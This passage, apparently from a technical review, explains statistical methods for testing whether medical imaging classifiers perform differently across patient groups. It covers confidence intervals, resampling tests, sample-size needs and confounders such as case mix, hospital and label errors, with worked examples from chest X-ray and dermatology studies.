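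The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every possible true sensitivity that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the possible true value instead of the observed value. For an observed sensitivity *s*, *n* positives and *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

(*s* + *z*² / 2*n* ± *z* √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n* + *z*² / 4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*² / *n*)

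When ten out of ten cases are detected, this gives an interval of 0.72 to 1. The next table shows the intervals for the three-group hospital example and for a version of group C with a fifth as many patients.

| Group | Detected | Sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 630 of 700 | 0.90 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| B | 168 of 200 | 0.84 | 0.78 to 0.88 |
| C | 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
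| Smaller C | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.39 to 0.78 |

The intervals for A and B overlap slightly before rounding, but a standard test of the difference between the two groups gives a *p* value of about 0.02. Overlapping intervals therefore don't show that two groups are equal.

The Wilson formula assumes that the positives are independent, which is wrong if some patients supply several images. The usual alternative is a bootstrap. The analyst draws patients at random from the test set with replacement, so the same patient can come up again, and includes all the images of each patient drawn. The analyst repeats this a thousand or more times, calculates the sensitivity in each sample, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the 95% interval.

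An interval based on repeated training runs can't replace either method, because every run uses the same test patients, and it can also be much too narrow. When Lotfinia and colleagues trained encoders from three random starting points, the largest and smallest race gaps in the FPR typically differed by only 0.013. For another of their models, resampling the patients gave an interval of 0.184 to 0.275 for the same kind of gap.

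### Testing whether a gap is larger than chance would produce

Since the observed gap is above zero even when all groups have the same true sensitivity, a test has to compare it with the gaps that chance alone would produce. Lotfinia and colleagues do this in six steps:

1. Calculate each group's sensitivity and the gap between the highest and the lowest.
2. Draw as many patients as the test set contains, with replacement and with all of their images.
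3. Calculate each group's sensitivity in this sample and subtract the same group's sensitivity in the full test set. The remainder is sampling error.
4. Subtract the lowest of these errors from the highest. The result is a gap due to chance.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 1,000 chance gaps. Their average is the difference expected by chance.
6. Count the chance gaps that are at least as large as the observed gap, add one, and divide by the number of samples plus one. This is the *p* value.

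Suppose one sample from the hospital example gives sensitivities of 0.91, 0.82 and 0.65. The errors are +0.01, −0.02 and +0.05, so the chance gap is 0.07. Over many samples, the chance gaps would average about 0.05. Almost none would reach the observed gap of 0.30, so the *p* value would be 1/1,001, the lowest that 1,000 samples can give.

This method tests all the groups together, whereas the toolbox by Sutariya and Petersen uses a permutation test to check whether one group differs from a comparison group. It divides the difference between the two groups by its standard error, then repeats the calculation many times, each time shuffling the group labels among the patients. The *p* value is the share of shuffles that produce a result at least as extreme as the real one.

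Dividing by the standard error (studentising) matters when the groups have different numbers of positives. Suppose two groups of equal size have 20 and 180 positives, and the classifier's true sensitivity is 0.85 in both. The standard error of the difference is 8 percentage points. Shuffling gives each group about 100 positives, which reduces the standard error to 5 points. Without studentising, the observed difference would look unusually large next to the shuffled ones, and the test would too often find a difference where none exists.

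Someone who tests 20 groups at the 5% level should expect about one false finding even if the classifier works equally well in all of them. Two corrections are common. Suppose five tests give *p* values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.20:

- The Holm–Bonferroni correction compares the smallest with 0.05 / 5, the next with 0.05 / 4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here, two differences are significant. The chance of even one false finding is at most 5%.
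- The Benjamini–Hochberg correction compares the values with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and accepts everything up to the last one that passes. Here, four differences are significant. On average, at most about 5% of the findings should be false.

Sutariya and Petersen use the first correction, and Lotfinia and colleagues use the second. The first correction is safer when a single finding could lead a hospital to reject a model, while the second is better for screening many groups for problems to follow up.

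Fewer tests also need less correction. Comparing every pair among 40 groups takes 780 tests, but comparing each group with one comparison group takes 40. Neither correction helps if the analyst looks at the results first and tests only the groups that stand out, because the calculation leaves out the comparisons made by eye.

### Why the test should resample patients

Lotfinia and colleagues checked how much it matters to treat patients rather than images as the unit. They shuffled the recorded race labels among patients, giving all of a patient's images the same label, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. They did this 100 times for models of 13 findings built on two encoders. A sound test should give *p* below 0.05 in about 5% of cases.

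| Measure | Share with *p* below 0.05, counting images | Share with *p* below 0.05, resampling patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 21% | 6.5% |
| FPR | 52% | 5.2% |
| AUROC | 13% | 6.2% |

Counting images produced about four times as many false findings as it should have for sensitivity, and ten times as many for the FPR. The excess is probably larger for the FPR because most images don't show a given condition, so each patient contributes more repeated images to it. Resampling patients still produced slightly too many false findings for sensitivity.

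The researchers also tested how often patient resampling would detect a real problem. They added random noise to the scores of the smallest shuffled group, with the same standard deviation as the scores. The test detected a significant difference in sensitivity only about half the time, so it could miss a classifier that works much worse in one group.

### Gaps in nine published studies

Resampling patients requires each patient's scores, which published papers rarely provide. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore used a simpler test for other researchers' results. It assumes that all groups have the same sensitivity, simulates the number of detected cases in each group from its number of positives, and compares the simulated gaps with the published one. Only nine of the 22 studies they examined reported the necessary numbers.

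The nine studies contained 49 differences in sensitivity or FPR between patient groups, and 36 were significant. For the 21 differences from chest X-ray studies, the researchers also enlarged the chance gaps to allow for repeated images, using ratios from their own models. Sixteen of the 21 remained significant.

These examples show how much the number of positives matters. All the *p* values include a correction for multiple comparisons.

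| What the classifier detected | Groups | Positives in smallest group | Sensitivity gap | Expected by chance | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | Skin tone | 100 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| Malignant skin lesions | Skin tone | 48 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| Malignant skin lesions, common diseases only | Skin tone | 16 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Brain tumours with an IDH1 mutation | Race | 15 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
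| Brain tumours without it | Race | 9 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.52 |

The two rows for skin lesions come from different classifiers. The gap of 0.20 would be alarming if it were real, but with 16 positives in the smaller group, chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.12.

The reanalysis is good evidence that chance doesn't explain most of these published gaps, but it doesn't show that three-quarters of diagnostic classifiers have real gaps. The researchers chose studies to cover different kinds of imaging, several of the 49 differences involve the same patients, and large gaps may be more likely to get published. Outside chest X-rays, the test also treated every case as independent.

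### Estimating the spread between groups

A test can show that the groups differ, but it doesn't estimate by how much. A plain bootstrap, in which the analyst recalculates the highest sensitivity minus the lowest in each resample, gives a misleading interval for the gap because the observed sensitivities already contain sampling error and resampling adds more. In the earlier example of five groups with 20 positives each and a true gap of zero, the observed gap averages 0.19 and the bootstrapped gap about 0.26.

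A plain bootstrap interval also almost never includes zero, because a gap can't be negative, so an interval above zero doesn't prove that the groups differ. One of Lotfinia and colleagues' models had a race gap in AUROC of 0.041, with a bootstrap interval from 0.017 to 0.112, but the recentred test gave *p* = 0.54.

Lum and colleagues use the variance of the groups' sensitivities instead of the gap, because the variance's average error is known. That error is the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, and subtracting it gives a corrected estimate. In the hospital example, the correction lowers the standard deviation between groups only from 0.159 to 0.155. With a tenth as many patients and the same sensitivities, the corrected value would be 0.12.

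To get an interval, the analyst must correct for the error that the bootstrap adds as well. If the true sensitivity of a group is *s*, the variance of its bootstrapped sensitivity is:

2*s*(1 − *s*) / *n* − *s*(1 − *s*) / *n*²

This is nearly twice the usual squared standard error. In each bootstrap sample, the double-corrected estimator calculates this quantity for every group, using the group's sensitivity in that sample, and subtracts the average of these values from the variance between groups. The interval is the middle 95% of the results.

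Lum and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance in 1,000 simulations.

| True performance | Group sizes | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
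| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The double correction clearly works in these conditions, but most medical audits have far fewer than 100 groups, and the simulations don't show how well it works with three or five. A standard deviation also doesn't identify which group does worst. If the analyst names two groups before seeing the results, an ordinary interval for the difference between them is easier to interpret. For groups A and C, this interval runs from 0.20 to 0.40.

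### Why a non-significant gap is not evidence of equality

P-WIN is a program that warns staff in a children's intensive care unit that a patient may soon deteriorate, for example by needing resuscitation or a breathing tube. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, tested it for 90 days at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia without showing the alerts to staff. There were 99 deteriorations among 62 patients, and P-WIN gave a warning 1 to 24 hours before 73% of them.

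P-WIN's sensitivity was 0.83 for white patients (95% confidence interval, 0.72 to 0.93) and 0.57 for Black patients (0.33 to 0.81). Because the *p* value for this difference was 0.07, Tweedy and colleagues reported that P-WIN "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups." They acknowledged that the small number of events in some groups limited the power of these tests.

The data don't support the claim of fairness. Given the two intervals, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 52 percentage points. Only 15 Black patients had an event, and a study would need about 48 independent events in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one between 0.83 and 0.57.

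The data also don't prove that P-WIN works worse for Black patients. The test treated the 99 events as independent, although some children had several, so the *p* value probably overstates the evidence for a difference. P-WIN missed many more events in Black patients during these 90 days, but nobody yet knows how much of the difference would persist.

Researchers who want to show that two groups are nearly equal need to decide in advance the largest difference they would accept, such as 5 points, and then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. When a result is not significant, Lotfinia and colleagues report the smallest observed gap that would have been significant, which they estimate as the average chance gap plus 1.645 times the standard deviation of those gaps. Readers can use this figure to see how large a gap the test could have missed.

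### Showing that every group reaches a floor

A hospital may care more that sensitivity is high enough in every group than that it is equal across groups. It can set a minimum acceptable sensitivity, or floor, and require evidence that every group exceeds it.

Suppose the minimum acceptable sensitivity is 0.80. For each group, the analyst calculates the probability that a classifier with a true sensitivity of exactly 0.80 would detect at least as many cases as this one did. A group passes if this probability is 5% or less, and the classifier passes only if every group passes.

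This procedure needs no correction for multiple tests. A classifier whose true sensitivity is below 0.80 in some group can pass overall only if it passes in that group, which happens at most 5% of the time. Testing more groups can only make it harder to pass.

The binomial distribution gives the number of cases that the classifier must detect in each group:

| Positives in the group | Cases it must detect | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 0.90 |
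|---|---|---|
| 13 or fewer | Cannot pass | 0% |
| 14 | 14 | 23% |
| 20 | 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 45 | 62% |
| 100 | 87 | 88% |
| 200 | 170 | 99% |

With 13 positives, a classifier with a true sensitivity of 0.80 would detect every case with probability 0.80¹³, or 5.5%, so even a perfect result can't show at the 5% level that sensitivity exceeds 0.80. With 14 positives, the probability falls to 4.4%, and a perfect result is enough. The test allows no misses until there are 22 positives, when it allows one, so a classifier is less likely to pass with 20 positives than with 14.

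In the hospital example, group A passes easily and group C fails. Group B has an observed sensitivity of 0.84 but also fails, because its 168 detected cases are two short of the required 170. The hospital therefore lacks strong evidence that group B's true sensitivity is above 0.80, but the result doesn't show that it is below.

A good classifier can easily fail when it has to pass in every one of many groups. If its true sensitivity is 0.90 in each of five groups, and each group has 100 positives, it would pass in all five only 52% of the time. With 200 positives per group, it would pass about 95% of the time. A hospital that can't collect that many positives has to choose a lower floor or accept weaker evidence, and it should decide before seeing the results.

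### How many patients a study needs

To estimate a sensitivity of about 0.85 to within 5 percentage points, a study needs 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² = 196 positives in the group.

Detecting a difference between two groups takes more. The standard formula for the number of positives in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)))² / (*a* − *b*)²

Here *a* and *b* are the true sensitivities, *m* is their average, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For sensitivities of 0.85 and 0.75, *n* is about 250.

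Dividing the number of positives by the prevalence gives the number of patients to recruit in each group:

| Aim | Positives per group | Patients at 10% prevalence | Patients at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate 0.85 to within 0.05 | 196 | 1,960 | 19,600 |
| Detect 0.85 against 0.75 | 250 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Detect 0.85 against 0.80 | 906 | 9,060 | 90,600 |

If a group makes up 5% of a clinic's patients and the prevalence is 1%, finding 250 positives from that group would take about 500,000 patients.

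The table assumes one independent case per patient and a single comparison chosen in advance. With ten comparisons and the 0.05 significance threshold divided by ten, detecting a difference between sensitivities of 0.85 and 0.75 takes about 425 positives per group instead of 250. If patients have repeat images as often as in Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray data, it takes roughly 520 images to provide as much information as 250 independent positives.

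Estimating a small difference precisely requires even more data. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) simulated two groups with true sensitivities of 0.95 and 0.90. The smaller group made up 20% of the people, and 20% of each group were positives. To have a 95% chance of estimating the 5-point difference to within 1 point, a study needed at least 96,000 people with known outcomes, of whom only about 3,840 would be positives from the smaller group.

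Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) proved in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* that the amount of randomly sampled data needed to reliably test the largest distance of any group from the average grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. Each additional attribute with two values doubles the number of groups, and therefore the data requirement.

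The proposed alternative measures the average distance from the overall result among a chosen share of the worst-off groups. The data requirement then grows at most with the square root of the number of groups, so going from 16 groups to 64 at most doubles it instead of quadrupling it. However, one badly served group has less effect on the result, which is a serious drawback for anyone concerned with worst-group sensitivity.

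### Estimates that use data from other patients

When a group has too few positives, a statistical model can use data from other patients, but this requires assumptions that can't be tested with the small group's own data.

Ji and colleagues also use people whose true outcomes are unknown. They first learn from people with known outcomes how each group's scores correspond to the probability of a positive outcome, assuming this relationship is broadly similar across groups. They then use it to estimate that probability for everyone else. For a diagnostic classifier, the estimated sensitivity would be the expected number of positives above the threshold divided by the expected total number of positives.

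They tested the method on data about income, credit, bank marketing and criminal reoffending. With 200 known outcomes, it estimated the difference in sensitivity between groups more accurately in 31 of 32 comparisons than a method using only those outcomes. In one typical case, the average error fell from 14.3 to 4.3 percentage points. But its intervals tended to be too narrow as the number of known outcomes grew, probably because the assumed relationship between scores and outcomes was slightly wrong. Adding more people with unknown outcomes can't correct such an error. In medicine, a classifier may give low scores to patients with an unusual form of a disease, and this can be detected only by including such patients with a confirmed diagnosis.

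Other methods pull each small group's result toward those of the other groups. In the simplest version, called empirical Bayes, the estimate is:

average + *v* / (*v* + *e*²) × (observed sensitivity − average)

Here *v* is the true variance between groups and *e* is the group's standard error. Suppose the average sensitivity is 0.85 and the standard deviation between groups is 0.05. A group with 12 of 20 cases detected would get an estimate of 0.78 instead of 0.60, while a group with 120 of 200 detected would get 0.65. The first estimate is reasonable if the group resembles the others, but if the classifier detects only 60% of the group's cases, the estimate hides most of the group's shortfall from the average.

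*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a more flexible version that can estimate separate effects for age, race and sex, add an effect for a particular combination of them, and account for patients' medical histories. A penalty keeps each effect near zero unless the data support it.

Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts which patients with diabetes will return to hospital within 30 days. Their samples of 5,000 admissions had 32 groups, nearly half with fewer than 25 members. The estimates for small groups were much closer to the true values than the raw results were. The 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time and were up to 20% narrower than standard intervals. The improvement was modest, however, and the intervals for the share of missed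 cases were still so wide that they called the comparison inconclusive and warned against reading it as evidence of equal performance.

When patients' racial groups are unknown, some researchers use surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that a patient belongs to each group, and count the patient partly in each. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, show that even small errors in these probabilities can distort a group's estimated sensitivity if the errors differ between missed and detected cases. Suppose a group supplies 10% of the positives, and both its estimated sensitivity and the overall sensitivity are 0.80. If the probabilities of belonging to the group are on average 2 percentage points too low among missed cases and correct among detected ones, its true sensitivity is about 0.77. The analyst can't measure these errors without knowing the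 patients' actual groups, so Wastvedt and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation over a plausible range of errors and reporting the widest interval.

### Synthetic test images

Generating synthetic positives removes the shortage of data. Watanabe and colleagues had 81,600 synthetic melanoma images, 13,600 for each skin type, so sampling error was negligible. But the results apply to patients only if a classifier responds to synthetic images as it would to real ones, and if the images generated as melanomas really look like melanomas.

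Watanabe and colleagues compared three classifiers on synthetic and real images and concluded that the patterns were similar. Their figures give only partial support:

| Classifier | Attribute | Gap, synthetic | Gap, real | Worst group, synthetic | Worst group, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGuide | Sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | Women | Women |
| MelaNet | Sex | 0.01 | 0.09 | Women | Women |
| SkinLesionDensenet | Sex | 0.10 | 0.16 | Men | Men |
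| DeepGuide | Age | 0.11 | 0.10 | 30 | 20 |
| MelaNet | Age | 0.43 | 0.63 | 20 | 30 |
| SkinLesionDensenet | Age | 0.07 | 0.22 | 30 | 70 |
| DeepGuide | Skin type | 0.03 | 0.17 | IV | I |
| MelaNet | Skin type | 0.13 | 0.34 | IV | V |
| SkinLesionDensenet | Skin type | 0.13 | 0.15 | IV | I |

For every classifier, the synthetic and real images gave the same worst-off sex but different worst-off age groups and skin types. Eight of the nine gaps were smaller on the synthetic images. Small groups in the real data may have exaggerated the real gaps and caused some of the disagreement about the worst group, so the comparison can't show which results are closer to the truth.

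The quality of the synthetic images also depended on how many real images the generator was trained on. Quality was highest for ages 50 and 60, each of which supplied more than 10% of the training images. Synthetic images are therefore likely to be least reliable for the groups with the fewest real patients, where an auditor would need them most.

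## How to find out what a gap is caused by

A significance test can show that a gap is too large to be due to chance, but not why it exists. Patients in one group may have earlier-stage disease, be older, attend a different hospital, or have less accurate reference labels. The classifier may also be worse at recognising the same disease in that group. Each explanation needs a different check and often a different remedy.

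### Case mix

Most diseases are easier to detect once they are advanced, so a group's sensitivity depends on its case mix, which is how its positives are distributed by severity, stage or type of disease. Diagnostic researchers call this the spectrum effect. Suppose two groups each have 200 positives, and a classifier detects 60% of early cases and 95% of advanced cases in both groups.

| Group | Early cases | Detected | Advanced cases | Detected | Sensitivity |
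|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 140 | 133 | 0.845 |
| B | 120 | 72 | 80 | 76 | 0.74 |

The classifier is equally sensitive in both groups at each stage. The gap of 10.5 percentage points arises because 60% of group B's cases are early, compared with 30% of group A's.

To check for this, the analyst can reweight group B to match group A's case mix. Each early case in group B then counts as 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5 of a case, and each advanced case as 0.70 / 0.40 = 1.75. The weighted number detected is 72 × 0.5 + 76 × 1.75 = 169 out of 200, a sensitivity of 0.845, so the gap disappears.

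If the classifier detected only half of group B's early cases, group B's sensitivity would be 0.68 and the gap 16.5 points. Reweighting group B to group A's case mix would leave a gap of 3 points, but reweighting group A to group B's mix would leave 6, because early cases make up more of group B's mix. An analyst who reports a reweighted gap should therefore name the case mix used and give the sensitivity at each stage.

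The type of disease matters as well as its stage. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) found that sick patients whom the classifier called healthy were more likely than other sick patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have fluid around the lungs. In the MIMIC-CXR data used by Glocker and colleagues, such fluid appeared in 38% of white patients' images that showed any disease but in only 27% of Black patients'. Black patients therefore had a smaller share of the cases that are easier to detect, which would tend to lower the classifier's sensitivity to "any disease" for them even if it detected each disease equally well in both groups.

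When there are too many characteristics to tabulate, regression can estimate the effect of each while holding the others constant. Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, used regression to study a network that classifies patches of mammograms as normal or possibly abnormal. Its sensitivity was 0.927. Misses were 1.04 times as likely where the abnormality was a distortion of the tissue pattern (*p* < 0.001). They were 1.21 times as likely for white patients, but this association was much less certain (*p* = 0.050).

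Anatomy can also make one group's images harder to read. Breast tissue can leave the lungs underexposed on a chest X-ray, and *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) investigates whether this affects classifiers. One check is to have radiologists read the same images. If their sensitivity differs between the groups as much as the classifier's does, the difficulty of the images is a plausible cause. When Yang and colleagues made this comparison, the classifier's gaps were larger than the radiologists'.

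A gap that reweighting removes can still harm patients. The classifier misses 52 of the 200 sick patients in group B and 31 of the 200 in group A. The extra misses in group B are early cases, and for many diseases treatment helps most when it starts early.

### Hospital, age and view

Combining data from several hospitals can create a gap that doesn't exist at any of them. Suppose sensitivity is 0.90 at one hospital and 0.70 at another, for both groups. If 160 of group A's 200 positives come from the first hospital but 40 of group B's 200 do, overall sensitivity is 0.86 in group A and 0.74 in group B.

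The public chest X-ray collections come from quite different hospitals. In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues noted that the National Institutes of Health hospital treats more complicated cases, that CheXpert contains more cases from specialist care, and that the MIMIC-CXR images come from an emergency department.

Lotfinia and colleagues compared race groups across and within hospitals. In their combined test data, all Hispanic patients and 75% of Black patients came from MIMIC-CXR, while 77% of Asian patients came from CheXpert. The table shows how many of their 117 chest X-ray models had a significant race difference.

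| Measure | Hospitals combined | MIMIC-CXR alone | CheXpert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| FPR | 117 | 107 | 54 |

An analyst who looked only at the combined data would have concluded that most of the models had a race gap in sensitivity. But the drop from 70 to 0 doesn't prove that hospitals explain the whole gap, because each hospital has fewer patients and its tests can detect only larger gaps. For example, the median race difference in AUROC was about the same in MIMIC-CXR alone (0.060) as in the combined data (0.059), but it was harder to distinguish from chance in MIMIC-CXR because the difference expected by chance rose from 0.035 to 0.046.

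A better test uses patients from both hospitals by averaging the gaps within each. On this test, at most 6 of the 117 models had a significant race difference in sensitivity, so differences between hospitals probably explain much of the combined gap. Sex differences were more persistent. They were significant in 54 models in the combined data and in 28 to 43 when Lotfinia and colleagues compared men and women within hospitals, with or without matching on age and X-ray view.

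Age explains most of the differences between insurance groups. Medicare is the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, and 81% of its patients' images came from people aged 60 or over. The share was 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left Medicare patients out of their 2021 comparison for this reason. Lotfinia and colleagues instead compared the insurance groups within age bands:

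| Insurance groups compared | Models with a significant FPR difference | Median difference | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within hospitals | 116 of 117 | 0.089 | 0.020 |
| Within hospitals and age bands | 18 of 117 | 0.063 | 0.054 |

Within age bands, the median difference was only slightly larger than chance would produce. Race differences in the FPR persisted more, and were significant in 88 models even when hospital, age band and X-ray view were all held constant. However, when patients were divided this finely, typically only about a quarter of the resampled datasets had the images needed in every group to compare AUROC by race.

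A gap may still need action even if hospital or age explains it. If group B's patients mostly attend the hospital where sensitivity is 0.70, they need the classifier to improve there. The comparison within hospitals shows only that changing how the classifier handles group B specifically would not help.

### Errors in the reference labels

A group's measured sensitivity can be too high or too low if doctors fail to record some of its disease. Suppose 100 patients in a group have the disease, 60 with obvious signs and 40 with subtle ones. The classifier detects 54 of the obvious cases and 16 of the subtle ones, so its true sensitivity is 0.70. Its measured sensitivity would be 0.90 if doctors recorded only the obvious cases, and 0.40 if they recorded only the subtle ones.

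| Cases in the records | Positives | Detected | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
| All obvious cases, half the subtle ones | 80 | 62 | 0.78 |
| Half the obvious cases, all subtle ones | 70 | 43 | 0.61 |

Doctors are more likely to overlook subtle disease, so measured sensitivity will often be too high in a group they underdiagnose. It can be too low if a radiologist's follow-up report omits an obvious condition that is already known, and the labelling software treats unmentioned conditions as absent. Labelling healthy patients as sick also tends to lower measured sensitivity, because each correct negative call for those patients then counts as a miss.

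A related problem, verification bias, arises when the classifier's result affects who gets a confirmatory test. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 70 of 100 patients who have a disease, and doctors biopsy all 70. If they also biopsy 24 of the 30 it misses, measured sensitivity is 70 / 94 = 0.74. If they biopsy only 6, it is 70 / 76 = 0.92. A group with less follow-up can therefore appear to have far fewer missed cases.

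The remedy is to test a random sample of the patients in each group whom the classifier classifies as negative. If a 20% sample finds six cases, each represents five cases in the group, which gives an estimated 30 missed cases and the correct sensitivity of 0.70. In a real study, the estimate would vary with the sample.

When software extracts labels from radiology reports, an expert can check some of the labels by rereading the reports. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), a radiologist checked 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that software had labelled "no finding" and found the label correct for only 64.1% of them. Label accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40. The classifiers also did worst on the oldest patients, so wrong labels may partly explain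 why. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* describes a comparison of four labelling programs with three radiologists that also found age bias in the software.

Zhang and colleagues' check makes errors by the software a less likely explanation for race gaps, but it doesn't rule out errors by doctors. Their radiologist read the reports without seeing the X-rays, so they couldn't find disease that the original radiologist had missed. The check also left out images that the software had labelled as diseased, which are the positives used to calculate sensitivity.

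Another check uses outcomes recorded separately from the X-ray report. Zhang and colleagues looked at in-hospital deaths and long stays among patients with the same predicted probability of "no finding". The share with long stays differed between age groups, which could mean that the labels were less accurate for some ages or that hospitals treat older patients differently. These data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

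### The dispute over underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded in 2021 that chest X-ray classifiers selectively underdiagnosed under-served patients and might be amplifying doctors' biases. Researchers disputed in two 2022 letters whether the study's data could support these conclusions. In one letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu argued that researchers must account for confounding factors before attributing a difference to a patient group.

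In the other letter, Bernhardt and colleagues described three problems that the study could not separate. The groups differed in characteristics such as age, they differed in how common each disease was, and doctors might have mislabelled some groups more often than others. Resampling patients can correct for differences in age and prevalence, but mislabelling is harder to fix because the same signs on an X-ray may count as disease in one group and as healthy in another. They argued that relabelling the images is the most effective remedy.

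They also pointed out that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues divided each collection at random, so any bias in the doctors' records would affect both the training and the test labels. If a classifier had learned the doctors' mistakes, it would agree with the mistaken test labels, and the test might show no gap. The test would also count it as an error when a fair classifier recognised disease that the doctors had missed. The measured gap can be trusted only if the test labels are mostly right, but then the training labels are mostly right too, and the classifier can't have learned the bias from them.

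This is a strong objection to treating the gaps as a measure of learned bias, but it doesn't fully explain the pattern in the study. A fair classifier would appear to make extra false alarms in the underdiagnosed groups, whereas the study generally found fewer false alarms there. A test with biased labels can also detect a learned bias. If doctors record a subtle sign as disease less often in one group, and the classifier can recognise that group from the image, it may learn to score the sign lower there. It would then miss even the cases that the doctors did record.

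The 2021 study had already acknowledged that the labels might contain doctors' biases and that the labelling software could be a large source of bias. Its team replied to both letters in the same journal. Two members of the team also co-wrote the 2022 study in which a radiologist checked the labels.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker then tested part of their letter's argument in the 2023 study by Glocker and colleagues. They resampled the test images so that race groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. The table shows how the gap in sensitivity between white, Asian and Black patients changed.

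| Condition and collection | Original gap | Gap after resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Any disease, CheXpert | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Any disease, MIMIC-CXR | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Fluid around the lungs, CheXpert | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Fluid around the lungs, MIMIC-CXR | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The results support the objection for "any disease", where most of the gap came from differences in age and prevalence, but not for fluid around the lungs. As Glocker and colleagues acknowledge, resampling can't correct wrong labels, so we can't tell from these results whether doctors' underdiagnosis affected either comparison.

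Glocker and colleagues also tested each collection's model on the other collection. The shifts in sensitivity and FPR stayed much the same, which they took as a sign that the test patients, rather than the models, caused the shifts. But both models were trained on labels extracted from US hospital reports, so they could have learned similar biases.

### Why even an optimal model can have a gap

Sensitivity would generally differ between groups whose data differ, even if there were no labelling errors and the model calculated every patient's risk exactly. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show this in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*.

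Suppose an X-ray shows either a faint shadow, which means a 20% risk of disease, or a clear mass, which means an 80% risk. These risks are the same in both groups, and the model classifies a patient as positive if the risk is 50% or more.

| Group | Faint shadow | Clear mass | Sick patients | Detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 20 + 80 = 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| B | 160 | 40 | 32 + 32 = 64 | 32 | 0.50 |

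The 30-point gap arises because more of group B's disease occurs in patients whose X-rays suggest a fairly low risk. No model could estimate these risks better from the same X-rays.

Label shift is an exception. The disease is more common in one group than another, but sick patients' data look the same in every group, and so do healthy patients' data. Any model that doesn't use group membership then has the same sensitivity in every group, however accurate it is. An optimal model that does use membership gives lower risks to the group with less disease and can detect a smaller share of that group's cases.

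The exception probably applies only rarely to chest X-rays. Glocker and colleagues cite research in which neural networks predicted patients' race from X-rays with high accuracy. The images must therefore differ between race groups among sick patients, healthy patients, or both.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted evaluation to test whether a known difference between groups explains a gap. For group B in the example, it works as follows:

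1. Choose the variable that might explain the gap, here the type of finding on the X-ray.
2. Weight every patient in both groups by the share of patients with the same finding who belong to group B. The weight is 160 / 260 = 0.62 for a faint shadow and 40 / 140 = 0.29 for a clear mass.
3. Calculate sensitivity for the weighted patients. The 52 sick patients with a faint shadow count as 32, and so do the 112 with a clear mass. The model detects only those with a clear mass, so sensitivity is 32 / 64 = 0.50.
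4. Subtract this from group B's actual sensitivity: 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.

If the result is zero, the mix of findings accounts for the whole difference between group B and the overall population. Something else contributes if the result is clearly different from zero.

Which variable to control for depends on why the groups differ, so the analyst needs to know something about the disease and how the data came about. If the disease looks different in one group, or if the same findings indicate different risks in different groups, neither the findings nor the true diagnosis alone will generally explain the gap. In that case, the analyst can control for the model's risk score, which tests whether patients with equal scores are equally likely to be sick in every group. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white patients in how well the scores for "no finding" matched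 the labels.

Pfohl and colleagues tried their method on US census data. When a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, the other recorded characteristics explained much of the difference between racial and ethnic groups. Those characteristics generally did not explain the difference when a model predicted who had public health insurance, and adding race and ethnicity to that model improved its predictions for nearly every group.

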